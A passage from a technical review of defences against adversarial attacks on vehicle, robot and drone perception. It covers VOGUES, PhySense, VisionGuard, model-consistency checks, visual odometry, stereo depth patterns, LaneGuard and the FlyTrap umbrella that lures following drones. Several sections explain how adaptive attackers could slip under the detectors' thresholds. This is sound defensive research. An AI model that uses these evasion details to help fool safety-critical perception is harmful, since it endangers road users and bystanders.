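Like VG*, PercepGuard cannot detect a hiding attack that leaves no boxes. If the attack starts after the tracker has found a pedestrian, the track ends, as it would if the pedestrian walked behind a van. Man and colleagues suggest using lidar to check for objects that the camera has missed. Other defences, including PhySense and VOGUES, examine further properties such as texture or body pose, but they too need some evidence that the object exists.

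Genuine but unusual motion causes the opposite error. A person standing on the back of a moving lorry moves at vehicle speed, and a car in a traffic jam may move at walking pace. Small measurement errors can also look like sudden movements, because Liu and colleagues' method calculates acceleration from three successive positions. At ten frames per second, a 5-centimetre error in one position changes the estimated acceleration by 5 metres per second squared in that frame and by 10 in the next, as much as hard braking.

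Liu and colleagues show a clean track in which sharp braking briefly raised the energy to about the threshold of 0.2. A sticker attack kept the energy between roughly 0.6 and 0.9 for as long as the sticker was effective. Requiring the energy to stay high for several frames would prevent the false alarm from braking but would delay the response to a real attack. Pedestrians and cyclists are harder to judge this way because their normal movements are less regular, and their clean and attacked tracks overlap more than those of buses and trucks.

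## Checking several properties of an object over time

An attacker who shifts a car's bounding box sideways can make the car appear to change lanes. The label stays correct and the track still resembles a car's, so PercepGuard, the check by Man and colleagues, raises no alarm. But the false track conflicts with the images, because the car's wheels and bumper have not moved with the box. Several attack detectors from 2024 therefore compare more properties than the label and track.

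### Matching each object with its parts

Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), in *VOGUES*, start from the principle that a visible object has visible parts. Their attack detector takes the camera's frames, together with the boxes and labels from the object detector and tracker, and works in five steps:

1. A network cuts each person or vehicle out of the frame.
2. A pose estimator, a network that locates parts, marks the head, limbs and torso of a person, or up to 20 points on a vehicle, such as wheels and bumpers.
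3. The program draws the smallest box that contains each set of parts.
4. It pairs these boxes with the tracker's boxes, one to one and within the same class. The boxes in a pair must overlap by at least 0.5.
5. If any box or set of parts has no partner, the program raises an alarm.

When an attack hijacks a track, the tracked box contains no object parts, and the object's parts appear elsewhere without a box. A hiding attack also leaves parts without a box, so VOGUES can detect it, while VG* and PercepGuard cannot. If an attack changes a car's label to "person", the car's parts have no car box to match.

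The overlap rule matters because a hijack can also stretch a box. Suppose a parked car's parts span 100 pixels and an attacker widens its box to 250 pixels, so that the car appears to block the lane. All the parts still lie inside the box, but the overlap is only 0.4, which is too low for a match. The rule tolerates a sideways shift of up to a third of the box's width. In the earlier hijacking example, the track moved by a quarter of a width after the first fake box and by three quarters after the second, so the alarm would come at the second attacked frame.

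This matching happens within one frame. Earlier frames matter mainly in a further check, which runs if every box has been matched. A recurrent network trained on ordinary videos predicts how each set of parts should look next, and the program raises an alarm if the actual parts differ too much from the prediction. This check is meant to catch an attacker who moves the parts along with the box. Some body points, such as the head and neck, are harder to move this way than others, so a partly successful attack tends to make the detected person's limbs look impossibly stretched.

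Muller and colleagues first tested four digital attacks: tracker hijacking, hiding, misclassification, and cooling-shrinking, which suppresses every track. VOGUES detected all the attacks on vehicles in 197 driving videos and 99.49% of those on people in 19,562 images. Both rates were the same for all four attacks, which suggests that the attacks did not disturb the pose estimator. The attacks were also easy to notice, since each hijack moved a track by 200 pixels.

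For the physical tests, the team used a small projector and a 40-inch monitor on the back of a vehicle. They counted only attacks that had fooled the tracker or object detector. VOGUES detected all 32 attacks on pedestrians and about 91% of the 69 on vehicles, or 95 of 101 in total. The attacks it missed typically involved mislabelled vehicles that were far away in the dark.

VOGUES raised false alarms on 1.78% of 1,600 clean driving samples and 2.98% of 1,442 clean samples representing video surveillance. The paper also gives an overall rate of 3.29%, which is higher than both rates and so cannot be their average. Weighted by the number of samples, the average is about 2.3%. Most false alarms came from the pose estimator, for instance when it found two sets of parts for one object. On sports images the rate rose to 20.2%, because the object detector often drew one box around a blurred crowd,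 while the pose estimator found several people in it.

VOGUES detected 98.48% of attacks that relabelled stop signs as pedestrians, and PercepGuard detected 99%. VOGUES did better against tracker hijacking and cooling-shrinking attacks, none of which PercepGuard detected.

VOGUES cannot detect creation attacks, because a realistic picture of a person also has a head and limbs. It would probably also miss stickers that change a sign's label from "Stop" to "Speed Limit 45", because Muller and colleagues suggest using a sign's corners as its parts, and the corners don't move when the label changes.

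### What "30 times stronger" measures

Muller and colleagues write in their abstract that an adaptive attacker needs changes to the image 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. The rest of the paper does not derive this number, but reports that adaptive attacks needed 49.9% more change than ordinary ones, or about 1.5 times as much.

In the paper, the adaptive attacks changed the average pixel by 127.27 on a scale of 255, or 49.9%. The 49.9% figure is therefore probably the size of the adaptive change as a share of the full brightness scale, not an increase over ordinary attacks. If the ordinary attacks changed the average pixel by about 4 levels, the ratio would be 30. That fits the paper's description of the ordinary noise as almost imperceptible, but it remains a guess.

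On this reading, the factor compares the average change per pixel in two digital attacks. With no limit on the change, the adaptive attack could always evade VOGUES, so the team measured how much change this took. It took 49.9% with the check on the parts' movement and 21.9% without it, so using earlier frames more than doubled the change an attacker needed.

A more realistic simulation allowed changes only on surfaces that a projector could reach, but did not limit brightness. Over 40 simulated drives, 85% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, VOGUES detected 10%, and another 5% failed to achieve their goal.

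VOGUES did much better on real roads and at a building entrance. The team filmed 86 adaptive attacks there, and VOGUES detected every one that had fooled perception. Muller and colleagues attribute this to their weak projector, which could change the image by only a tenth of the brightness scale from two metres away. They estimate that an attacker would need a projector costing about $13,000 in dim light and $375,000 in daylight. The daylight figure looks too low, because in their formula the required brightness rises in proportion to the surrounding light, which is more than a hundred times stronger by day. Cost is a real obstacle to projection, but this may not be true of monitors, which the team used for the misclassification attacks on vehicles.

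### Combining size, texture, behaviour and surroundings

PhySense, by Yu and colleagues, proposes a correct label as well as raising an alarm. It takes the camera's frames and the object detector's output, and a further network estimates a three-dimensional box around each object. PhySense then collects four kinds of evidence:

- **Size.** It compares the object's dimensions with those of labelled objects in a training collection. If 300 cars and one pedestrian in the collection are about 1.8 metres wide, width alone gives an object of that size a 300/301 chance of being a car.
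- **Texture.** It samples eight small regions of the object, records whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours, and estimates the class from the resulting patterns.
- **Behaviour.** A recurrent network processes the object's position, size, velocity and acceleration over time, and outputs probabilities for behaviours such as "vehicle turning left". Simple physical rules then remove impossible answers.
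- **Interactions.** A set of rules finds objects that are close together or about to cross paths, and assigns each pair to one of 25 types, such as a vehicle giving way to a cyclist.

An object's interactions with other road users help detect an attack because those road users react to the real object. If a patch makes the object detector classify a car as a person, the driver behind still follows it as they would any other car.

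PhySense combines the evidence in a conditional random field, a model that chooses labels for all the objects in a scene together. In slightly simplified notation, it looks for the labels $y$ that maximise

$$E=\sum_{k}\Big[\sum_{f}p(y_k\mid f)+\sum_{b}p_b(k)\,w_1(y_k)+\sum_{j}I(k,j)\,w_2(y_k,y_j)\Big]$$

For each object $k$, the first sum adds the probabilities of label $y_k$ given the object's size and texture. The second adds the probabilities $p_b$ of behaviours that belong to that label. In the third, $I(k,j)$ is 1 if objects $k$ and $j$ interact and 0 otherwise. PhySense learns the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ from data, so a behaviour can have more weight for one class than for another.

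Suppose a patch makes the object detector label a car "person" while another car follows it. With invented numbers, the terms for that car might be:

| Evidence | If the label is "car" | If the label is "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Texture | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Behaviour | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Interaction with the car behind | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Total | 2.55 | 0.76 |

The patch has distorted the texture, but the total still favours "car". Because this differs from the object detector's label, PhySense raises an alarm and suggests "car" instead.

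PhySense uses earlier frames in its behaviour network and in a shortcut for labelling objects. The shortcut matches each object with the same object in earlier frames. If PhySense's earlier label agrees with the object detector's current one, PhySense keeps it. It runs the full calculation only for new objects and those whose labels disagree. This saves time but may help an attacker, because a wrong label that PhySense has already accepted could persist for as long as the object detector keeps producing it.

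Yu and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 and a standard tracker with digitally inserted patches and simulated projections. They turned each pattern with the object's surface and removed it when the surface faced away from the camera. They kept only sequences in which the attack changed a correct label:

| Recordings | Patch | Attacks detected | Labels corrected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Large | 99.65% | 98.34% | 5.14% |
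| nuScenes | Small | 100% | 98.15% | 4.76% |
| KITTI | Large | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| KITTI | Small | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| CARLA | Large | 99.88% | 98.86% | 5.05% |
| CARLA | Small | 99.85% | 98.94% | 5.23% |

Most of the errors confused cars with trucks, which an automated vehicle would usually treat alike. The paper's false negative rates on nuScenes, 5.4% to 5.6%, are inconsistent with its other figures. It defines false negatives as objects that both the object detector and PhySense labelled wrongly, but PhySense left fewer than 2% of the wrong labels uncorrected.

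Yu and colleagues also retrained PhySense without each kind of evidence in turn. The share of corrected labels fell from 98.3% to 70.2% without size, 83.3% without behaviour, 87.0% without texture and 88.6% without interactions. Size, the most useful property, does not require a sequence of frames, but it needs a good estimate of the three-dimensional box, which comes from another network that uses the same camera images. The patches in these tests were made to fool the object detector. A patch that also distorted the size estimate would remove the most useful evidence for correcting the label.

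Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) then tested PhySense on the road for 8.6 hours in a Tesla Model 3. They put printed patches, screens and projections on a small two-door car and an SUV, in places that included car parks, residential areas and main roads. On the project's website, they describe the results as similar to those on the recordings, but slightly worse because other objects sometimes blocked the view. According to the paper, the attacks targeted research software, YOLOv3 and the standard tracker, so the drives are not evidence that the patches fooled Tesla's own driving software or that PhySense protected it.

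The team also tested attackers who knew about the defence. They call PhySense "not bulletproof", but conclude that an attacker would find it much harder to change several physical properties consistently over time. The difficulty probably depends on the true and false labels, because a car differs from a pedestrian in every property but from a small truck in only a few.

PhySense covers only misclassification, because a hidden object has no bounding box to measure. It was tested on five classes (bicycle, bus, pedestrian, car and truck), but not on road signs. In simulation, its processing delay shifted the car's path by less than 3 centimetres on average.

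### Looking for an attack in the car's own motion

Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionGuard*, look for attacks in the car's speed and position instead of measuring the attacked object. (Their system is unrelated to VG, which has the same full name.) They argue that no printed attack works equally well throughout a car's approach. If a stop sign keeps disappearing from the object detector's output and coming back, the car will brake, speed up and brake again.

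The team watched published videos of earlier attacks and noted when each attack stopped working. Even the poster by Eykholt and colleagues, which produced the wrong label in every sampled frame, failed at some points in the video. The team had no such timings for several other attacks, so the survey supports only the claim that attacks tend to fail at some moments.

They also offer a proof that the chance of fooling every frame falls exponentially with the number of frames. The proof multiplies the chances for each frame, as if the frames were independent. An attack that works in 99% of frames would then have a 49% chance of working in 70 frames in a row. But if the 70 frames were so correlated that they amounted to only three independent ones, the chance would be 97%. Newer attacks such as the *MotionPatch* clothing also aim for a steadier effect, which makes the car less likely to change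 speed.

The attack detector takes data from the satellite positioning receiver and the inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. A Kalman filter combines their data into an estimate of the car's position, heading and speed. A statistical forecasting model called ARIMA, which extends recent trends, then uses earlier estimates to make a short-term and a long-term forecast of the same quantities. The short-term forecast uses five values spread over the last 25 time steps to predict one step. The long-term forecast uses the last five steps to predict the next five.

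At each step the program measures how far the actual state $S_t$ is from the two forecasts:

$$r_t^{\text{short}}=\|S_t-S_t^{\text{short}}\|,\qquad r_t^{\text{long}}=\|S_t-S_t^{\text{long}}\|$$

If both differences exceed their thresholds (0.2 and 0.4 in the main tests), the program enters a warning state, typically for 50 steps. Ordinary braking can trigger a warning too, so the program then adds up the differences from the start of the warning, $t_w$:

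$$A=\sum_{t\ge t_w}\big(r_t^{\text{short}}+r_t^{\text{long}}\big)$$

It reports an attack if $A$ passes a further threshold, such as 10, before the warning ends. Otherwise it resets $A$ to zero. Suppose a car brakes smoothly for a clean sign. The two differences might total 1.1 at the first step, when the braking begins, and 0.1 at each of the next 49. The sum is then 6.0, which is too low to raise an alarm. If the sign keeps disappearing, the car's speed keeps changing, and the two differences might total 0.35 per step on average. The sum then passes 10 at the 29th step.

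This method can respond to hiding, creation and misclassification attacks, including attacks on systems that combine a camera with lidar, because it relies only on their effect on the car. But that effect must be irregular. If a patch hides a stop sign in every frame, the car drives past at a steady speed, as it would on a road without a sign, so the method does not detect the attack.

### Nine attacks in simulation and one on hardware

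Han and colleagues say they evaluated nine attacks, but their main table of simulation results lists seven combinations of attack and goal, using six methods. Five combinations hid or relabelled a stop sign, one created a false sign, and one hid a bench from a camera and lidar together. They ran each combination ten times in a driving simulator and detected every attack. For three of the methods, they also varied the weather, light, road surface, starting speed and sign angle, and again detected every attack.

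Detecting every attack means less if clean drives produce similar values of $A$. In a separate test with 20 clean and 20 attacked runs per condition, the team varied the threshold for $A$ and obtained AUCs between 86% and 93%, so no threshold separated the two groups perfectly. Heavy rain, dense fog and a very bumpy road also caused false alarms, because they made the object detector's output unstable even without an attack.

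The hardware test used a single attack, a colour-printed stop sign designed to escape detection. A small unmanned vehicle started 10 metres from the sign at 5 metres per second. It had no satellite receiver, so its position came partly from a detailed map. The attack detector raised an alarm in all 30 runs with the attacked sign. With clean signs, the false positive rate was 0% when the sign stood to the left and 3.3% when it stood to the right. The detector also identified the attack in 15 further scenes with one or two pedestrians.

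In the attacked hardware runs, the sums $A$ averaged 7.1 and 8.3 for the two sign positions. Both averages are below the threshold of 10 used for the main simulation results, so the team must have lowered the threshold for the real vehicle. A manufacturer would probably have to tune it for each car model. The alarm came at the 40th frame, after 1.3 seconds. At its starting speed, the vehicle would have covered two thirds of the distance to the sign by then.

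Nobody optimised an attack against this method. Han and colleagues considered an adaptive attacker by varying their own thresholds and arguing that no known technique produces a perfectly steady attack. They also excluded screens, projectors and moving patches, and assumed the motion sensors are trustworthy. They acknowledged that an attacker who knew the length of the warning could project a pattern, wait for the warning to end, and project it again.

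### Comparing two models within one frame

A car that runs several vision models already has a second opinion on every frame. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines the pixels of each object. Two results match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough, for example by half. If the object detector reports $N_{\text{det}}$ objects, the segmentation model reports $N_{\text{seg}}$, and $M$ pairs match, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two matched shares, which simplifies to

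$$C=\frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}}+N_{\text{seg}}}$$

With ten objects from one model, eight from the other and seven matches, $C$ is 14/18, or 0.78. The program flags the frame if $C$ falls below a threshold, without using any earlier frames.

The team tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images with digital noise of up to 16 levels out of 255. Every pair reached an AUC above 85%, and the best reached 99.9%. The best pairs had similar designs. Noise made for one model also harmed the other, but the two models then reported different false objects in different places, so very little of their output matched.

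Chen and colleagues also printed a stop sign with the ShapeShifter attack, optimised to fool the object detector, and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, while the segmentation model still found it. The program recorded an alarm, but the team had not connected it to the driving software. The test is useful evidence that two models can disagree about a real printed object, but it used only one sign, made to fool one of the two models, and provides no detection rate or count of false alarms.

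The score works less well for a small attack in a busy scene. Suppose both models would normally find the same ten objects, and a patch hides one of them from the object detector. Nine pairs still match, so $C$ is 18/19, or 0.95. That is higher than the 0.91 that one pair of models averaged on clean images. The score would fall sharply only if the hidden object were one of very few in view.

A program could instead raise an alarm for every object without a partner, as VOGUES does, but a clean score of 0.91 means that roughly 9% of the reported objects have no partner even without an attack. A frame with ten objects from each model would contain nearly two such objects on average. A tracker could reduce these false alarms by following each disputed object and raising an alarm only if the models kept disagreeing about it. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour and recording 30 frames per second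 captures about 11 frames as it approaches from 25 to 20 metres. That is enough to ignore a disagreement that lasts for one or two frames, although ordinary mistakes can last longer.

When two models disagree, earlier frames can also help decide which is right. If both models detected a stop sign at 40 metres and only one detects it at 25, the sign is probably still there. A single frame would show the disagreement but not this evidence for the sign.

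### When one attack fools both models

Chen and colleagues then attacked both models at once. The scores for the two models are mean average precisions:

| Attack | Object detector | Segmentation model | Consistency $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the object detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
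| On both, with a reward for agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Fooling both models raised the consistency score even before the attacker tried to make their outputs agree. Rewarding agreement raised the score further but made the attack slightly less effective. The AUC was still 95% when the attacker put 99.5% of the weight on agreement.

That result is encouraging but narrow. The scores in the table match those of a RetinaNet object detector and a Mask R-CNN segmentation model, which have different internal designs, but Chen and colleagues recommend pairing models with similar designs. Noise transfers more easily between similar models, so an attacker might find it easier to make the outputs of such a pair agree.

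The attacks also aimed to cause as many errors as possible across the whole image, but a physical attacker may want only one. If a patch hides the same stop sign from both models and affects nothing else, all the remaining objects match and $C$ does not fall. A realistic picture of a sign that both models accept would not lower $C$ either.

Earlier frames can still expose such an attack if the shared error appears in only some frames or makes the object move in an impossible way. VOGUES gives the best available measure of how much earlier frames help, because its adaptive attacker had already made the parts agree with the box in each frame. Checking the parts' movement more than doubled the change the attacker needed to make, but most of the simulated attacks limited to projectable surfaces still succeeded.

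## Attacks on depth, position and target following in vehicles, robots and drones

Some attacks can cause a crash without changing an object's label. A stereo camera outputs distances, a lane-centring system outputs a line for the car to follow, and a drone that follows a person steers by the person's position and size in the image. If one of these outputs is wrong, PercepGuard has no false label to compare with the object's track. An attack detector needs a second estimate of the same distance or position, which may come from the robot's own movement, a map or another sensor.

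### Visual odometry and reprojection error

Visual odometry estimates a camera's movement from the images it records. It follows distinctive points, called keypoints, such as the corners of windows and road markings, whereas optical flow estimates the motion of every pixel. Once a program has a keypoint's position in three dimensions, it can calculate where that point should appear after any given camera movement. For a point $X$ metres to the right of the camera, $Y$ metres below it and $Z$ metres ahead, the position in the image is

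$$m_x=f_x\frac{X}{Z}+c_x,\qquad m_y=f_y\frac{Y}{Z}+c_y$$

where $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the focal lengths in pixels and $(c_x,c_y)$ is the optical centre of the image. The reprojection error is the distance between this predicted position and the place where the point actually appears.

Visual odometry normally searches for the movement that makes these errors smallest. Xu, Deng and Zhang, in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, a 2025 conference paper, use the errors to test the movement that the robot's software has already estimated:

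1. The program finds keypoints in the newest frame by looking for pixels that differ sharply in brightness from the pixels around them.
2. It calculates the three-dimensional positions of earlier keypoints by comparing their places in several past frames.
3. It moves those points according to the robot's estimated motion and projects them into the newest frame.
4. It pairs each projected point with the nearest similar keypoint.
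5. It adjusts the robot's estimated position and orientation to reduce the errors as far as possible, then averages what remains.

Suppose a car drives 1 metre straight ahead between two frames, but false data make its software estimate that it also moved 0.2 metres to the left. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image centre at 960, the horizontal positions before the adjustment in step 5 are:

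| Keypoint, with its position in the first frame | Predicted from the claimed movement | Observed | Error in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb, 10 m ahead and 2 m right | 1,204.4 | 1,182.2 | 22.2 |
| Lamp post, 20 m ahead and 3 m left | 812.6 | 802.1 | 10.5 |
| Building, 50 m ahead and 5 m right | 1,066.1 | 1,062.0 | 4.1 |

The average error is 12.3 pixels, but if the pairs are correct, step 5 can remove all of it by moving the estimated position 0.2 metres back to the right. The method relies on a false prediction landing near the wrong keypoints, which creates pairs that no single position can satisfy. A drift slow enough to keep the pairs correct might therefore leave little error.

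The method has four alarm rules, two for the whole image and two for individual objects:

| Attack | Reprojection error | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| False movement data | High across the image | None |
| False position, for example from fake satellite signals | Low across the image | The claimed position jumps |
| Hiding | Low where the object should be | The object's box disappears |
| Misclassification | Low inside the object's box | The label changes |

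For hiding attacks, a low error is evidence that the object is still there. If a pedestrian walks behind a van, the van covers the pedestrian's keypoints. Unlike PercepGuard, this check can therefore in principle distinguish a pedestrian blocked from view from one hidden by an attack.

However, ordinary mistakes by the object detector also satisfy these rules. A clean stop sign that the detector misses for one frame still has all its keypoints, and the rules don't require the miss to last. The rules can also miss an attack. If a sticker produces the wrong label from the first detection onwards, the label never changes, so the fourth rule never applies.

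### What the tests of PhyScout and its successor cover

Xu and colleagues simulated their attacks by inserting false messages into the Apollo driving software as it ran in CARLA. One message shifted the car's reported sideways position by 0.2 metres per frame for ten frames. The car steered to correct the false deviation and hit a roadside obstacle. The error reached 132, above the alarm threshold of 40. Other messages changed the car's reported position, made an obstacle disappear, or changed a vehicle's label from "car" to "bird".

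The paper reports that the method detected 99.5% of the attacks, with average delays of 64 to 82 milliseconds, depending on the attack. In fog, the detection rate fell to zero for this method and for the two it was compared with, including PercepGuard. The object detector's boxes flickered in the fog, and keypoints were hard to extract. High speed also caused false alarms on motorways because it left fewer stable points to compare, but the paper doesn't give a false alarm rate.

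The inserted messages left the camera images unchanged, so the simulations don't show how a patch would affect the keypoints. The team also drove a small ground vehicle towards real patches, and one patch made its software label a stop sign "sports ball". The reprojection error stayed low, as the alarm rules require, because a patch moves in the images like any other surface. The paper presents these runs as examples and doesn't report a detection rate.

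The method builds on *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a system for self-driving cars by some of the same researchers. The two papers describe the same simulated attacks, with the same peak error of 132, so the later paper adds little independent evidence.

PhyScout also covers creation attacks by assigning the false object's estimated distance to the keypoints inside its box and checking whether they move as points at that distance would. Suppose the software detects a false car 10 metres ahead, but a keypoint in the car's box, 100 pixels from the image centre, is on a kerb 40 metres away. After the camera advances 1 metre, a point originally 10 metres away should be 111.1 pixels from the centre, but the kerb's keypoint is only 102.6 pixels from it. A picture on a wall would pass this test if the software estimated the wall's distance correctly.

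In indoor trials, a small vehicle approached printed stop signs from 5 metres away at an initial speed of 1 metre per second. PhyScout detected every attacked sign, whether it faced the vehicle or stood at 30 or 45 degrees, and raised no alarm for clean ones.

PhyScout also tested attackers who knew about the system. In one frame from a stationary car, the attackers had to move more than 62% of the keypoints by 15 pixels each to disturb the result. Optimised patches up to 96 pixels wide had almost no effect on the average error.

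Both tests tried to raise the error across the whole image, which would cause a false alarm. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign needs to raise the error only where the sign should be, because the hiding rule raises an alarm when the error is low. If a frame has 1,000 keypoints and the sign has 20, 62% means 620 points for the whole image and 13 for the sign. A printed sticker cannot easily shift those 13 points between frames, but a screen can change its picture. The 2025 paper reports no adaptive test.

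### False distances from stereo cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and this difference, the disparity, is larger for closer objects. If the lenses are a distance $B$ apart and the disparity is $d$ pixels, the object's distance is $Z=fB/d$. To find $d$, the software takes a small area of the left image and looks for the best match along the same row of the right image.

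A repeating pattern offers several good matches. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)$$

where $C$ measures the mismatch between pixel $x$ in the left image and pixel $x-d$ in the right one, $s$ is the width of one repeat in pixels, and $n$ is any whole number. Take a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart. An obstacle 7 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, disparities of 8 and 16 pixels match about as well, and they correspond to distances of 10.5 and 5.25 metres.

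Stereo matching can still find the right distance when a repeated pattern offers several good matches. In one test in *DepthVanish*, a simple repeated patch 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres. However, in *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to control the estimated distance precisely. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample a scene into pixels and calibrate the two images, which probably makes a wrong match fit slightly better than the right one.

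The tests covered two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one of those cameras, the ZED2, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In simulation, the attack could work at speeds up to 40 kilometres per hour.

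*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

The proposed defence uses similarity scores from the matching to detect and suppress false distances. For classical algorithms, it detects repeated patterns and prevents the software from selecting the wrong match. The team modified the neural networks themselves. The published descriptions concern the match between the left and right images and mention no comparison with earlier frames.

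Comparing frames over time could catch a sudden attack. At 30 frames per second, a car that seemed to jump 12 metres closer between two frames would have to be moving at 360 metres per second. A pattern that is present throughout the approach is harder to catch. If the stripes repeat every $w$ metres on the surface, their width in the image is $s=fw/Z$, and the false distance is

$$Z'=\frac{fB}{d+ns}=Z\,\frac{B}{B+nw}$$

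The stripes in the example repeat every 4 centimetres, so with $n=1$ the false distance is always 75% of the true one, assuming ideal cameras and software that keeps choosing the same wrong match. The obstacle then seems to approach smoothly, and its image grows at the rate expected from the false distances.

The car's own speed could still reveal the error. A car driving at 10 metres per second towards a parked vehicle would measure a closing speed of only 7.5, as if the parked vehicle were pulling away at 2.5. Visual odometry could show that the vehicle is stationary. If the vehicle ahead were moving, however, a difference of 2.5 metres per second in its speed would be believable.

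Other attacks create false distances without relying on simple repetition. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes strong light sources that make a stereo system match the wrong bright spots or lens flares and falsely report a nearby obstacle. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (2026), Zhao, Huai and colleagues optimised a pattern that makes an object's estimated depth blend into its surroundings. Retraining seems to offer limited protection. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), it made networks robust to known patterns but helped much less against new ones.

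### Checking the lane against a map

Lane-centring systems steer by the lane markings that a camera detects. An attacker can place a patch on the road that looks like dirt but makes the detected lane bend to one side, and the car follows it. *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks* (Sato, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LaneGuard, which compares the detected lane with the shape of the road on a public map.

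LaneGuard estimates the car's heading from its satellite positions at the current and previous frames. It then shifts the map's route sideways so that it passes through the car, because public maps usually show the middle of the road rather than individual lanes. Finally, it measures the area between the two curves over the next $D=20$ metres:

$$\delta=\int_0^D\big|\,\text{ShiftedRoute}(x)-\text{LaneCentre}(x)\,\big|\,dx$$

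With map data from OpenStreetMap, $\delta$ averaged 28.6 square metres in normal driving and 141.1 under attack. Sato and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 89.8, which detected 89% of 80 simulated attacks and gave a false positive rate of 12% on recordings of normal driving. In one false alarm, an inaccurate satellite position placed the car at the wrong point on the map, so the mapped route curved while the actual road was still straight.

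Taking the mean, median, minimum or maximum of values from recent frames did not improve the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. The team suggests that the heading assumption and the smoothing of the map route make neighbouring values almost identical. An error in the satellite position can also last for many frames, so averaging does not remove it.

On a 2-kilometre motorway drive at about 120 kilometres per hour, LaneGuard raised no false alarms. It missed the simulated attack four times, each time for a single 0.05-second frame. These results look much better than the earlier ones, but the drive lasted only about a minute and there was no patch on the road. The team simulated the attack by adding the average displacement from the earlier attacks to the detected lane, and that displacement was already well above the alarm threshold.

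An adaptive attacker could use a smaller displacement. The threshold corresponds to an average gap of about 4.5 metres, while Sato and colleagues describe a typical lane as 2 to 3 metres wide. Moving the detected lane sideways by 3 metres over the full 20 metres would give a $\delta$ of 60, below the threshold, if the map and heading were otherwise accurate. LaneGuard also redraws the route through the car's current position at every frame, so sideways drift does not accumulate in $\delta$. The team did not test adaptive attacks, but argued that a gradual one would give the driver time to take over.

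### Drones that follow a person

A drone that follows a person typically uses a tracker that receives an image of the person at the start and finds the best match in each later frame. The drone turns to keep the tracker's box in the centre of the image, and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The patterned umbrella in *FlyTrap* makes the tracker's box shrink, so the drone flies closer.

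If the tracker's box covers part of the umbrella with height $s_a$ instead of the whole person with height $s_h$, the drone stops at

$$d=d_0\,\frac{s_a}{s_h}$$

where $d_0$ is the original distance. For a person 1.8 metres tall and a drone 12 metres away, a box covering 90 centimetres of the umbrella brings the drone to 6 metres. To bring it within half a metre, the box must cover only 7.5 centimetres, a detail that may be too small to work from 12 metres. The team therefore optimised the pattern over simulated images at decreasing distances, so that the tracker would lock onto ever smaller parts as the drone approached.

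They tested this against four trackers. An experimenter carried the drone forwards until the box regained its original size. They tried patterns optimised for the whole approach on two of the trackers, and these brought the drone within half a metre in every run. Ordinary optimised patterns never did so on any of the four. They also report a 100% success rate at bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but this means little because the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres.

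The team then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to their software. Starting from 12 metres away, the DJI Mini 4 Pro came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and HoverAir, which normally follow from about 2 metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights respectively. Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on these drones, so opening an umbrella was not enough. Its pattern resembled a standing person, and the team had made it without optimising for the whole approach. They report no tests on these drones with a plain photograph of a person on the umbrella, which might also have worked.

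Attack detectors designed for cars did poorly against an adapted version of the attack. Besides the PercepGuard test described earlier, the team rebuilt VOGUES, which checks whether a box contains matching body parts, and optimised the umbrella to produce a false human pose:

| What the camera recorded | VOGUES alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | 66.3% |
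| Original attack | 88.8% |
| Attack adapted to VOGUES | 52.4% |

VOGUES still raised an alarm in about half of the adapted cases, but it raised more alarms for an ordinary umbrella. Loosening the thresholds enough to permit umbrellas would probably let most of the adapted attacks through.

The motion check by Han and colleagues looks for irregular changes in a vehicle's speed and position. It raised no alarm in a simulated attack at any threshold tested, although at some of those thresholds it raised false alarms during normal tracking. A tracker's bounding box changes smoothly, so the drone approaches the person smoothly instead of speeding up and braking. The test used only one attacked sequence of about 130 frames.

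Keypoints might provide better evidence, because the umbrella doubles in width in the image as the drone approaches from 12 metres away to 6, while the tracker's box returns to its original size. If the person were walking away at the drone's speed, the umbrella would stay the same size in the image. *FlyTrap* suggests that an attacker could defeat a keypoint check such as PhyScout by adding false feature points to the umbrella, but does not test this.

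## Attacks that exploit the use of image sequences

A car that uses several frames at once is not automatically harder to fool than one that uses a single frame. Earlier frames help if they show the scene correctly, but they add to the evidence for the wrong answer if they also contain the attacker's pattern. Some attacks target the way software combines images over time.

### Networks that remember earlier frames

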